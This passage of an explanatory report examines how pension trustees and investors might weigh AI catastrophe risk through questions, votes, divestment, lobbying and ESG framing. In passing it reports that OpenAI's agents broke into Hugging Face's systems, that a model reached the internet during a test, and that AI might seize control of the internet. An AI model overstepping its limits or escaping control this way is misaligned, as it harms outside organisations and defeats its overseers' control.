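| Sell AI shares purely because AI development seems wrong | No | Only if members would agree and the fund risks no significant harm |

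American and British trustees may discuss existential risk and take account of how fear of it could affect regulation or prices. They must look into only those AI risks that could seriously reduce members' pensions and that they can do something about, as they would with any other large exposure. No rule discussed here requires them to adopt a probability of extinction, and they could reasonably record that such a probability doesn't affect their choice of investments.

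Trustees must not spend members' money on their own convictions and find the financial reasons afterwards. They also should not refuse to examine a large AI exposure because the subject sounds like science fiction. If a fund had 30% of its money in AI-related shares and its trustees never discussed the 2026 break-ins, they might still win in court by pointing to other funds that did the same, but they would find it much harder to explain the omission to their members.

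## Choosing what to do: questions, votes, engagement and exclusion

The easiest thing a trustee can do about a large AI exposure is ask questions. Calvello, in Institutional Investor, suggests several that pension funds could put to the private equity firms that invest for them. What controls does a company have on its AI, and who outside the company can verify that they work? How quickly would the fund find out if a control failed? Who is accountable, and what could the fund lose if the AI harmed somebody else? Does anyone have the authority to halt deployment, and have they ever used it? He also suggests asking whether the company follows a preparedness framework, which is a plan for spotting dangerous abilities in a model and responding to them.

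Suppose a trustee asks who has the authority to halt a release. "Safety is our top priority, and our leadership takes it very seriously" is a bad answer because the trustee can't check it. A good answer might be that the head of security can stop a release without the chief executive's approval, did so in March after a model reached the internet during a test, and had an outside firm review the fix. The trustee can then ask for the firm's report.

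Outside verification matters most because a company can answer honestly and still be wrong. According to California's complaint, OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only when Hugging Face reported it. Until then, OpenAI's managers could have sincerely told an investor that their monitoring worked.

Investors in private funds get the least information, whereas owners of listed shares at least get public filings and votes. A pension fund usually joins a private fund as a limited partner, supplying money and leaving the decisions to the manager. Calvello points out that the pension fund learns only what the manager chooses to share, and he thinks almost no managers are being asked whether they looked into safety before investing. Open MIC's *Anthropic and Washington* describes an analysis of private companies whose generative AI has military uses, which found that more than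 180 pension funds had invested in companies developing "high-risk" AI.

A private investor has one advantage in that it can negotiate before it commits money. It could, for example, insist on being told about serious incidents within two days. Calvello gives no example of an investor's questions making an AI company safer, so for now the best reason to ask them is that the answers could change whether a fund invests or on what terms.

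### What large owners ask of companies

Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, has published some of the more demanding expectations. In *Responsible artificial intelligence*, Tangen and Smith Ihenacho hold boards accountable for how their companies develop and use AI. They want companies to have independent checks, regular audits and effective human control, to evaluate what would happen if a system failed, and to add safeguards for systems that pose particularly severe risks. They write of "severe and uncharted risks" but don't mention extinction.

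Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) compares several other owners' policies. Legal & General, the British asset manager, wants each company to name a director or committee responsible for AI risk and to train its board at least once a year. Railpen, which manages British railway workers' pensions, may vote against the responsible director if there is evidence of "egregious social impact" and inadequate governance. San Francisco's and Vermont's public pension funds may do so if poor oversight of AI has materially harmed shareholders. Voting only after serious harm might prevent a second accident, but it can't prevent extinction.

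Many large investors have no such policy. In February 2026, Majority Action found that none of the 25 largest US asset managers or the 25 largest US public pension funds explicitly mentioned AI in their voting policies. That August, *Investor Expectations and Company Disclosures on Governance of AI* (2026), by the consultancy Sodali, found explicit expectations about AI at 26 of 65 major investment managers, but it also counted position papers.

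Engagement, meaning direct talks with companies, has mostly been about harms other than existential risk. California's teachers' pension fund spoke to 18 companies in 2025 about AI's effect on jobs. Federated Hermes focuses on application software companies, often smaller ones because their managers are easier to reach. That may be a good way to influence how businesses use AI, but few of those companies train frontier models.

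Calvello distinguishes "responsible AI", which covers matters such as bias, privacy and lost jobs, from "AI safety", which concerns whether a system will do what its makers want, especially under stress. He says investors have working groups and frameworks for responsible AI but almost none for AI safety. Norges Bank's demands for independent checks and human control are a partial exception.

It is hard to tell whether engagement on AI has changed much. Sodali found that 13 of the 30 largest companies listed in London mentioned AI training for the board and four discussed their directors' AI skills. Investors could probably raise those numbers, but a better-trained board wouldn't necessarily make AI models safer.

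### What shareholders have voted on

American shareholders can also put proposals to a vote at a company's annual meeting. Most of these proposals are advisory, so a board can ignore one that passes, although a high vote in favor is embarrassing. No AI proposal in the table came close to passing.

| Year | Company | What the proposal asked for | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Apple | More transparency about AI | 37.5% |
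| 2025 | Amazon | Report on AI, data centres and its climate targets | 20.1% |
| 2025 | Berkshire Hathaway | Board committee on AI risks | 3.56% |
| 2026 | Amazon | Report on AI, data centres and its climate targets | 18.4% |
| 2026 | Alphabet | Report on the risks of misusing outside data for AI | 12.3% |
| 2026 | Meta | Report on the risks of misusing outside data for AI | 10.2% |
| 2026 | Alphabet | Formal oversight of AI by the audit committee | 3.7% |

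The Apple figure comes from Sustainable Investor and the Berkshire figure from PRI's *Charter committee to address risks of AI development and deployment*. The other figures come from Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, also found that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026.

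No source counts AI shareholder proposals consistently for the whole period. Mishra's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* starts in 2022 and includes proposals on subjects such as child safety and water use if the company's business depends heavily on AI. Majority Action counted 18 votes on AI proposals in 2025. Glass Lewis' *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends Part 4* (2026) covers 11 proposals in 2026, which won 8.9% support on average, and dates the first AI proposals to 2024. The apparent drop from 18 to 11 may reflect only different definitions.

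Sodali reports that AI proposals win nearly twice the support of comparable ESG proposals. That pattern didn't hold in 2026, when environmental proposals averaged 16.5% support, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season*.

Founders' votes make outside support look lower than it is. Alphabet's founders held 52.9% of the votes at its 2026 meeting through shares that carry ten votes each. If they all voted against the data proposal, the 12.3% in favour came from the other 47.1%, so at least 26% of those votes supported it. The same calculation for Meta, whose founder held 60.8%, also gives 26%. Majority Action found that eight of the 18 proposals in 2025 won more than 20% of independent support and five won more than 30%.

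None of these proposals appears to have been about losing control of AI or about human extinction. Neither subject is on Mishra's list, which runs from board oversight to weapons development, or on Glass Lewis's list for 2026, though these lists are not exhaustive. The Berkshire proposal came a little closer than most because its supporting statement cited a warning from Warren Buffett about the "irreversible nature of AI development", but the rest of the statement was about risks such as discrimination, misinformation and lawsuits.

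One reason may be that OpenAI and Anthropic weren't listed during any of these voting seasons. Another, according to Glass Lewis, is that investors are reluctant to overrule a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta held their 2026 meetings in late May and early June, before the July break-ins, so a 2027 proposal about the security of AI testing could identify a much clearer problem.

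Getting a shareholder proposal onto the ballot may be harder, though. Companies that wanted to exclude a proposal used to ask the SEC's staff whether they agreed with the exclusion. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Governance Proposals Dominate the 2026 Proxy Season* (2026) explains that new SEC guidance in early 2025 gave companies more room to exclude proposals, and that the staff then stopped reviewing most requests before the 2026 season. Mayer Brown's *The 2026 Proxy Season Shareholder Proposal Trends* (2026) reports that submissions fell from 951 in 2025 to about 789 in 2026.

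The change can help companies keep proposals off the ballot. Amazon tried to exclude twelve in 2025, and four of them still went to a vote. In 2026 it tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals* reports that most other companies were cautious about excluding proposals, and that some shareholders sued companies that left theirs out. It also predicts that the SEC will make further substantial changes.

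### Why outsiders can't win a vote at Anthropic

Anthropic's public shareholders will lose any ordinary vote that its founders oppose. They own Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a single Class F share, held by a company owned by the seven co-founders, that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company warned buyers they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

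The founders each hold about 240 million ordinary shares, together roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, but neither this nor selling more shares to the public will reduce their control. A fund can't bypass the founders through Amazon or Google either, because those companies mainly hold Class N shares, which normally have no vote.

A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of Anthropic's directors. Its trustees, who include former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, have no financial stake in the company. Popular AI notes that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management (*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety.

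Outside shareholders could still matter in two cases. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders. The share also disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it.

For a trustee worried about AI, the value of this arrangement depends on the founders' judgement, because shareholders can neither slow Anthropic down nor hurry it. An investor will probably achieve more by talking to the founders than by filing proposals, and should ask for something they might agree to. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to accept embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company, even though it won't slow down alone. Investors could reasonably ask to see what those evaluators find.

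### Selling shares and refusing new money

Some investors may decide that they don't want to own a frontier developer at all. Kemp, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *Financing Our Final Hour*, make the broadest case for using investment to reduce catastrophic risks. They argue that funding such risks is wrong, and that a universal owner harms its own portfolio by doing so. They list six tactics: voting, public protest, lobbying governments, selling, reinvesting in safer alternatives, and buying a company outright to change it. (Nobody could do the last of these to Anthropic without the founders' consent.)

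Kemp and colleagues recommend starting with shareholder pressure if it could change a company in time, and escalating if it couldn't. They set the limit at five to ten years, depending on how urgent the danger is. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% covers only the next decade, so a trustee who accepts that estimate can't wait five to ten years to see whether pressure works.

AI is also a difficult target for campaigns. Kemp and colleagues think campaigns work best when there is an obvious villain, a better alternative to invest in, a well-funded organisation and real power over the companies. They rate advanced AI as "mixed" on the first two, because the same companies do both dangerous work and safety research, and as "medium" on investors' power. No campaign existed when they wrote.

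Selling listed shares has little direct effect on a company. If a fund sells $100 million of Anthropic shares, the money comes from another investor and Anthropic's bank balance stays the same. The sales hurt the company only if enough investors sell to keep the share price down, which would make it more expensive for the company to raise money by issuing shares and to pay staff in shares.

The fossil-fuel campaign is the best test of divestment so far. By 2022, 1,508 institutions with $40.43 trillion in assets had promised some form of divestment, though that figure covers everything they held, not just what they sold. Kemp and colleagues conclude that the campaign had done comparatively little financial harm to its targets, and that earlier campaigns against tobacco, gambling and arms had a negligible effect.

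In economic theory, when some investors refuse to own a company, the others have to hold a little more of it, and they demand a slightly higher return for the extra risk. In *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), the finance professors Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen found that divestment changed this return, known as the cost of capital, by too little to affect what companies chose to build.

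Campaigners usually aim instead to make an industry disreputable enough for governments to regulate it. Kemp and colleagues note that investor campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions were closely involved in the wider efforts that led to treaties banning these weapons. Nobody can say how much the investors contributed, but pressure for regulation is a more plausible way for divestment to affect AI than share prices are.

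Refusing new money is more direct, because the company doesn't get the cash unless somebody else provides it. Kemp and colleagues therefore think investors have the most power over private funding rounds, new bonds and initial public offerings. Even in an offering, the company may not receive all the money. Existing shareholders sold some of the shares in Anthropic's November sale, and the company received nothing from those.

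How much an investor's refusal matters depends on how badly the company needs the money. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion wants to raise $50 billion, and investors' refusals force it to accept a price 5% lower. It would give up about 3.4% of itself instead of 3.2%, which wouldn't stop any of its projects. A start-up with only one willing backer might have to close if that backer refused. Anthropic looks more like the first company at present, since Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand before the offering. But its spending commitments are several times that amount, so it may depend much more on lenders and new shareholders in a few years.

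Sources agree less about what exclusion costs investors. Kemp (2021) wrote that the evidence to date showed no financial loss from excluding fossil fuels or applying a wider ethical filter. The later chapter, which Kemp co-wrote, says more cautiously that divestment seems to have been prudent for fossil fuels but not for tobacco. Neither result is a good guide to AI, which makes up a much larger part of many funds.

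### Owning less AI or holding more cash

A trustee who only wants to protect the fund can change the portfolio without trying to influence anybody. In the earlier example of a forced halt to AI development, a fund with 30% of its money in AI-related shares lost 22%, because those shares fell by 50% and everything else by 10%. Moving a third of the AI holding into other assets would reduce the loss.

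| AI shares | Other assets | Cash | Loss in a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | none | 22% |
| 20% | 80% | none | 18% |
| 20% | 70% | 10% | 17% |

Most of the benefit comes from owning fewer AI shares. Putting the money in cash instead of other assets saves only one more percentage point of the fund if there is a halt. With a 3% chance of a halt each year, that saving is worth 0.03% of the fund a year. If cash earns 4 percentage points less than the other assets in years without a halt, holding 10% of the fund in cash costs about 0.4% a year, so cash is a poor investment on these numbers.

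A smaller amount of cash can still be useful for paying pensions. Suppose a $100 million fund pays out $2.5 million every six months. After a 22% fall, it would have to sell assets that were worth $3.2 million before the fall to make one payment. If prices then recovered, the sale would have lost the fund $0.7 million. Holding enough cash for six months of payments would avoid this loss and cost about $100,000 a year.

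Trustees also need to look beyond AI companies, because a fund could sell all its AI shares and still own a dozen businesses that rely on the same model. In its summary of a United Nations meeting on AI governance, PRI advises investors to consider how much they depend on particular developers and countries. Neither selling AI shares nor reducing this dependence makes a catastrophe less likely.

### Asking governments for common rules

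Developers say they can't slow down while their rivals carry on. A rule that binds all of them avoids this problem. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho expect comprehensive AI regulation to benefit the returns of Norges Bank's large investment fund, partly because companies would know who is liable for harm. They add that many experts and companies favour an international oversight body.

Few investors have joined in so far. PRI found that they were largely absent from the UN meeting, and a Railpen report records the same impression of policy debates in general (*Responsible AI*). *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026) describes roundtables that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has held with 62 institutional investors to work out what they could do.

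Investors have lobbied jointly before. Kemp and colleagues report that at the 2018 climate summit in Katowice, 420 investors managing more than $32 trillion called for stricter policies on emissions. The nearest equivalent for AI is a call for treaty talks on autonomous weapons, which 21 institutions with over $157 billion had signed, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Investor Statement on Autonomous Weapons launched at ICCR Conference in New York*. That is about one two-hundredth of the money behind the climate appeal, and the call concerns weapons rather than loss of control over AI in general.

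Joining such a group takes a fund little more than staff time, but Kemp and colleagues warn that lobbying works only if the industry is politically weak or the investors are strong enough to overcome it. The AI industry is not weak, and many of the investors who could oppose it own large parts of it. These investors might agree more easily on modest rules than on a general slowdown. If every frontier developer had to report serious incidents promptly and give outside testers access, trustees would have answers to most of Calvello's questions, even if their fund managers never asked them.

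## Telling a financial argument from a reputational or ESG one

A trustee who votes, sells or lobbies because of AI has to give a reason. If the reason is only that "AI is dangerous", members can't tell whether the trustee is protecting their pensions, protecting the fund's reputation or acting on a private conviction. Five questions help to tell these reasons apart, and they can be applied to other people's statements too.

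1. Does the statement name a route from the danger to a company's cash flows?
2. Does it put limits on the probability and the time?
3. Would it change a decision?
4. Would it still hold if the public didn't care?
5. Does the speaker apply it to similar holdings?

A financial argument shows how a harm would affect a company's cash flows. For example, if a model could break into a hospital's computers and the hospital could sue, an analyst can then ask how large the claim might be. "AI could be catastrophic for this company" is too vague for that. Extinction would end every company's cash flows, but this gives no reason to choose one share over another, so a trustee also has to ask whether an argument would change an investment decision.

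A rough probability with a date is more useful than a vivid description. Ortutay reports that Amodei warned in September that an AI able to seize control of the whole internet by directing large numbers of agents might be only six to twelve months away. Amodei gave a date but no probability, and his warning is hard to refute because a year without a takeover wouldn't show that AI was incapable of one.

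Trustees without a probability can work backwards from the decision. Suppose a developer's shares should beat the alternative by 3 percentage points in a normal year and do 50 points worse in a year with a serious accident. The trustee should sell if the yearly chance of an accident is above

3 ÷ (3 + 50) ≈ 5.7%

Somebody who thinks the chance is between 0.5% and 4% can keep the shares without settling on a figure.

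A loss is reputational if it depends on how the public reacts. If an AI agent destroys a bank's records, the bank will want compensation even if no newspaper reports it, whereas a boycott happens only if people care. A possible boycott can still be a financial risk, but to estimate it the analyst has to forecast public opinion instead of accidents.

Consistency is often the most revealing test. Suppose a fund sells Anthropic, saying that frontier AI is too dangerous, but keeps Google, which also trains frontier models and owns part of Anthropic. The fund must have another reason for treating the two differently. That reason may be good, for example that Google's other businesses would cushion a loss, but the fund should state it.

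An argument can fail all five tests and still be true. A church fund, for example, may refuse on principle to invest in AI developers and tell its members that this is the reason. The tests are for identifying moral or promotional claims presented as financial ones.

### What investors and analysts have said

Some fund managers were worried well before the break-ins of 2026. Naik and Kishan (2023), in *ESG fund managers who bet big on tech are worried about blowback*, quoted Marcel Stotzel of Fidelity International, who feared an "AI blowback" in which something unexpected caused a large market fall. His concern affected what Fidelity did, since it was talking to developers about safety features such as a "kill switch" in case AI systems went rogue. One of his examples was an accident with a self-learning fighter jet, which would be expensive whatever the public thought. But he gave no probability,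 and his remark that "it takes just one incident" applies to many industries.

Crystal Geng, an ESG analyst at BNP Paribas Asset Management, said, "We don't have tools or methodology to quantify the risk." BNP had asked companies how many jobs AI might cut, and Geng hadn't seen one that could give a useful number. If companies couldn't estimate their own job cuts, they were unlikely to have a good estimate of the risk of a catastrophe.

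In September 2026, Peck asked whether investors care about an AI apocalypse, and Naveen Sarma, a credit analyst at S&P, said "No." He added that the question of whether a company might end civilisation doesn't necessarily come up in meetings. This is defensible for a credit analyst, because a credit rating ranks borrowers by how likely they are to miss payments, and extinction would stop all of them from paying. Sarma's answer would be a mistake only if analysts also ignored a forced halt to AI development, which could leave a developer unable to pay its debts while other borrowers kept paying theirs.

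Malek, who told Peck he worried far more about operational failures like CrowdStrike's than about extinction, does name a possible cause of financial loss. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes names several: legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and damage to business customers' trust. Rolfes also calls AI going rogue an operational risk rather than a science-fiction problem, and expects the risk to grow as AI agents get more autonomy and more access to real systems. The difference between an operational failure and a loss of control is partly a matter of vocabulary, since the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was both.

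Hedge-fund leaders have been more willing to talk about extinction itself. *Chief Of World's Largest Hedge Fund Says AI Could Kill People* (McIntyre, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg interview with Greg Jensen, the chief investment officer of Bridgewater. Jensen said AI could wipe out humanity. He reasoned that if people can create something smarter than themselves that pursues its own goals, "the rest follows logically". He also said Bridgewater was making huge investments in AI.

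That isn't hypocritical, because selling AI shares wouldn't protect Bridgewater's clients from extinction. Jensen's warning therefore isn't an argument about what to own. He suggested that governments may need to slow AI down to put guardrails in place, which is advice for governments and voters.

Another hedge-fund manager, Paul Tudor Jones, told CNBC in May 2025 about a conference where AI experts took seriously a 10% chance of AI killing half of humanity within 20 years. This warning includes a probability and a time frame. About four billion people would survive such a disaster, so it could matter to a portfolio in ways that extinction can't, though hardly any fund has a model for it.

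Investors' written policies from 2025 and 2026 lead more directly to decisions, since they set out how a fund will vote. Railpen's policy is to vote against directors over "egregious social impact", even without a loss to shareholders. San Francisco's and Vermont's pension funds look for material harm to shareholders, which makes their policies easier to defend as financial, but the funds act only after the harm has happened.

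| Statement | Route to cash flows | Probability and date | Changes a decision | Holds if the public doesn't care | Applied to similar holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stotzel, 2023 | Partly: an incident sets off a market fall | "Short-term", no probability | Yes, talks with developers | Yes | Worries most about the largest tech companies |
| Malek, 2026 | Yes, operational or security failure | No | Not stated | Mostly | Could apply to any software company |
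| Rolfes, 2026 | Yes, several | No | Not stated | Yes, except for lost trust | Could apply to any developer of AI agents |
| Jensen, 2026 | Only through extinction | No | Not what Bridgewater owns | Yes | Covers all advanced AI |
| Railpen's voting policy | Not required | Not needed, because it acts after harm | Yes, votes against directors | Unclear | Yes |

Nobody in the table gave a probability. The well-known estimates come mostly from people who build or study AI, and they are usually for extinction, which makes them the least useful to an investor. An analyst could do much more with estimates for a forced halt or an accident too large for insurers to cover, but hardly anyone has published them.

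### What ESG practice covers

Most ESG work on AI is labelled "responsible AI" and covers subjects such as bias and privacy. Calvello writes in Institutional Investor that PRI, the CFA Institute (a professional body for investment analysts), the asset manager Nuveen and Railpen treat these subjects as governance risks. Loss of control is mostly missing from this work.

An analyst can count complaints about a biased hiring tool or ask how many people a company has dismissed. Evidence about loss of control is harder to get because it comes largely from developers' internal tests, which outsiders rarely see.

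The main reporting standards have the same gap. The SASB standards, which many companies use to report ESG matters that could affect their finances, set out topics for each industry. The December 2023 version for software and IT services covers energy and water use, privacy, data security, staff, intellectual property and competition, and disruptions to technology. A company following it would report how long its customers were without service, which would cover Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June 2026. The attack on Hugging Face fits less well, because the data-security measures deal mainly with breaches of a company's own systems, and in this case the company's product broke into another organization's systems. Under the European standards, each company decides whether AI catastrophe is a material subject.

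ESG ratings that compare a company with its rivals also can't reveal a danger that the whole industry shares. MSCI, one of the largest rating firms, grades how well a company manages financially relevant ESG risks compared with others in its industry. For software companies, the issues it weighs have included privacy, data security and the treatment of staff. If every frontier developer were equally likely to lose control of a model, the one with the best privacy policy could still get a top grade.

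An ESG fund does not necessarily hold fewer AI shares than other funds. Naik and Kishan reported in 2023 that funds with an explicit ESG objective held more technology than any other sector, because technology companies had low carbon emissions and high returns. Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia were the largest holdings of the biggest ESG exchange-traded fund. Broad ESG index funds usually keep each industry's weight close to the market's, so the rise in AI shares since 2023 has probably increased their exposure to AI.

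A saver who chooses an ESG fund for protection against an AI accident could therefore end up less protected. In the earlier example of a forced halt, a fund with 30% in AI shares lost 22%, while an ESG fund with 33% would lose 23.2%.

### Two opposite charges against the companies

David Sacks, who chairs the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, has long accused Anthropic of using fear for political advantage. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him: "I think this is becoming a panic." In September, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted help to slow the industry down. Sacks replied that they were free to slow down by themselves, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He told them to stop asking for an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel", and for an approval process that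 would override product liability.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) replies to the accusation that AI companies warn about AI risk out of self-interest. Some critics, he writes, think the companies are advertising how powerful their products are, and others think they want to distract people from present harms. The most popular version, he says, is that they want rules that only a few large, well-connected companies could satisfy.

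Alexander calls all of these theories "clearly false". He points out that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, more than half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer to a question with the same wording in 2023 was 5%. He also says that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb", and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies.

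The timing is good evidence that the leaders are sincere, because they voiced their fears before their companies existed and so had no share price to support. It is much weaker evidence about lobbying, because a company can honestly fear AI and still ask for the regulation that suits it best.

Anthropic's draft federal AI safety bill, which leaked in October, is a better test of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that policymakers had wanted to see Anthropic's published proposals written as a bill, and that the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices.

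Mowshowitz, who fears extinction far more than Sacks does, still criticized the draft. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he describes it as a variation on another bill, the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. The draft would have overridden so much state law that he didn't think it clearly better than passing nothing. Overriding state law is some evidence of self-interest, but it doesn't fit the cartel theory especially well, because it would help Anthropic's smaller rivals too. He also credits Anthropic with taking bold stands, some at substantial cost.

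People can accept part of Sacks's charge without sharing his conclusion. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) wants the government to regulate AI but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

Sacks's proposed alternative, using product liability to discipline developers, matters more to an investor than his accusation. From 9 December 2026 the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person won't have to prove the maker was careless. An investor who agrees with Sacks that the warnings are overblown still has to estimate what such claims could cost.

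Max Tegmark, the physicist who founded the Future of Life Institute, makes nearly the opposite charge, that Anthropic's leaders warn about self-improving AI while racing to build it. In a message to prospective investors quoted by Direct Message News, he said the leaders are "pedal to the metal" in private and boast that self-improving AI is their "competitive advantage". Sacks has lately moved closer to this view, arguing that Anthropic is racing towards self-improving AI faster than anyone.

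The companies' behaviour in June gives the charge some support. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies published warnings, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially to go public within about two weeks. That month, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026) noted that Anthropic had urged companies to consider slowing down or pausing, so Tegmark's complaint is about what Anthropic does after warning people.

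On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accuse the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving rules. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce AI risk, announced its support in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The signatories include Nate Soares and Steven Pinker, who has argued against fears of extinction for years. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, also lists Beff Jezos, the online name of Guillaume Verdon, who belongs to a movement that wants AI to advance faster. These signatories disagree so much about the danger that they can agree only about the company's conduct, so their signatures are little evidence of how likely extinction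 is.

AI developers usually defend continuing their work by arguing that if one stopped alone, it would hand the lead to less careful rivals. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Samuel Marks of Anthropic also named commercial pressure as one reason companies keep going. Amodei promised on the first day of trading that Anthropic "will not bend to either business nor political pressure". That promise was easy to make, so investors will learn more from whether Anthropic ever delays a profitable model for safety reasons.

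### When reputation is money

Anthropic's prospectus lists the company's safety advocacy as a business risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company told prospective investors its public positions could lead to "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Officials might investigate it, enforce rules against it but not its rivals, or treat it worse when awarding contracts. They might also refuse visas to its staff, which would make it harder to hire researchers. Anthropic said it still expects to keep speaking out.

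These losses are evidence against the theory that the warnings are only marketing, but they don't refute it, since Anthropic might expect to gain more from customers than it loses in Washington. Its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models had already led the president to order federal agencies to stop using them. Nolan reports that the company warned the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court case ends, so some customers might not return even if Anthropic wins completely.

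A reputational loss can be much larger than a legal one. If Anthropic permanently lost 5% of its sales and its value fell in proportion, shareholders would lose $75 billion, 50 times the $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Rolfes notes that safety is central to Anthropic's brand. That brand may attract cautious customers such as banks, but it could also make Anthropic lose more from an accident than a rival that never promised to be careful.

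Public hostility to the whole industry is harder to value. Before Anthropic's prospectus came out, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* relayed a CNBC report that the prospectus would discuss this hostility. Angry voters could bring about new taxes or limits on data centres, which would cost money even if the voters were wrong about the danger.

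Damage to a fund's own reputation can cost it money. A university endowment, for example, might lose donors by investing in an AI developer. But if a pension fund's members can't move their money elsewhere, bad publicity may embarrass the trustees without costing the members anything, and trustees who sell for that reason are protecting themselves.

### What the ESG label gains and costs

Calling AI catastrophe an ESG issue gives it to stewardship teams, which already have ways to act on it. They meet company boards, know how to file proposals and belong to investor groups that share the cost. Fidelity, for example, was able to ask about kill switches without creating a new department. A fund without such a team might take years to build the same contacts.

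The ESG label also has drawbacks. In the United States, it can subject an investment decision to anti-ESG laws even if the reasoning is purely financial. Inside a fund, it may send the subject to a team that writes reports while the portfolio managers carry on as before. Under this label, loss of control also has to compete for attention with bias, privacy and jobs, which are easier to measure and have organised groups campaigning on them.

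Calvello avoids the ESG label. He writes that nobody is asking asset owners to "expand ESG into speculative territory", and calls the lack of scrutiny a "due-diligence gap". That wording is easier to defend to a sceptical board, but the argument still lacks estimates of probability and loss.

An American pension plan is safest leaving out the ESG label and describing the exposure. "A court order could stop three of our ten largest holdings from releasing new products" gives a board something to investigate, whereas "AI raises serious ESG concerns" doesn't. A British charity whose supporters care about AI may find the label useful because it shows that the trustees have considered more than returns, but the charity would still need to tell supporters how many AI shares it owns.
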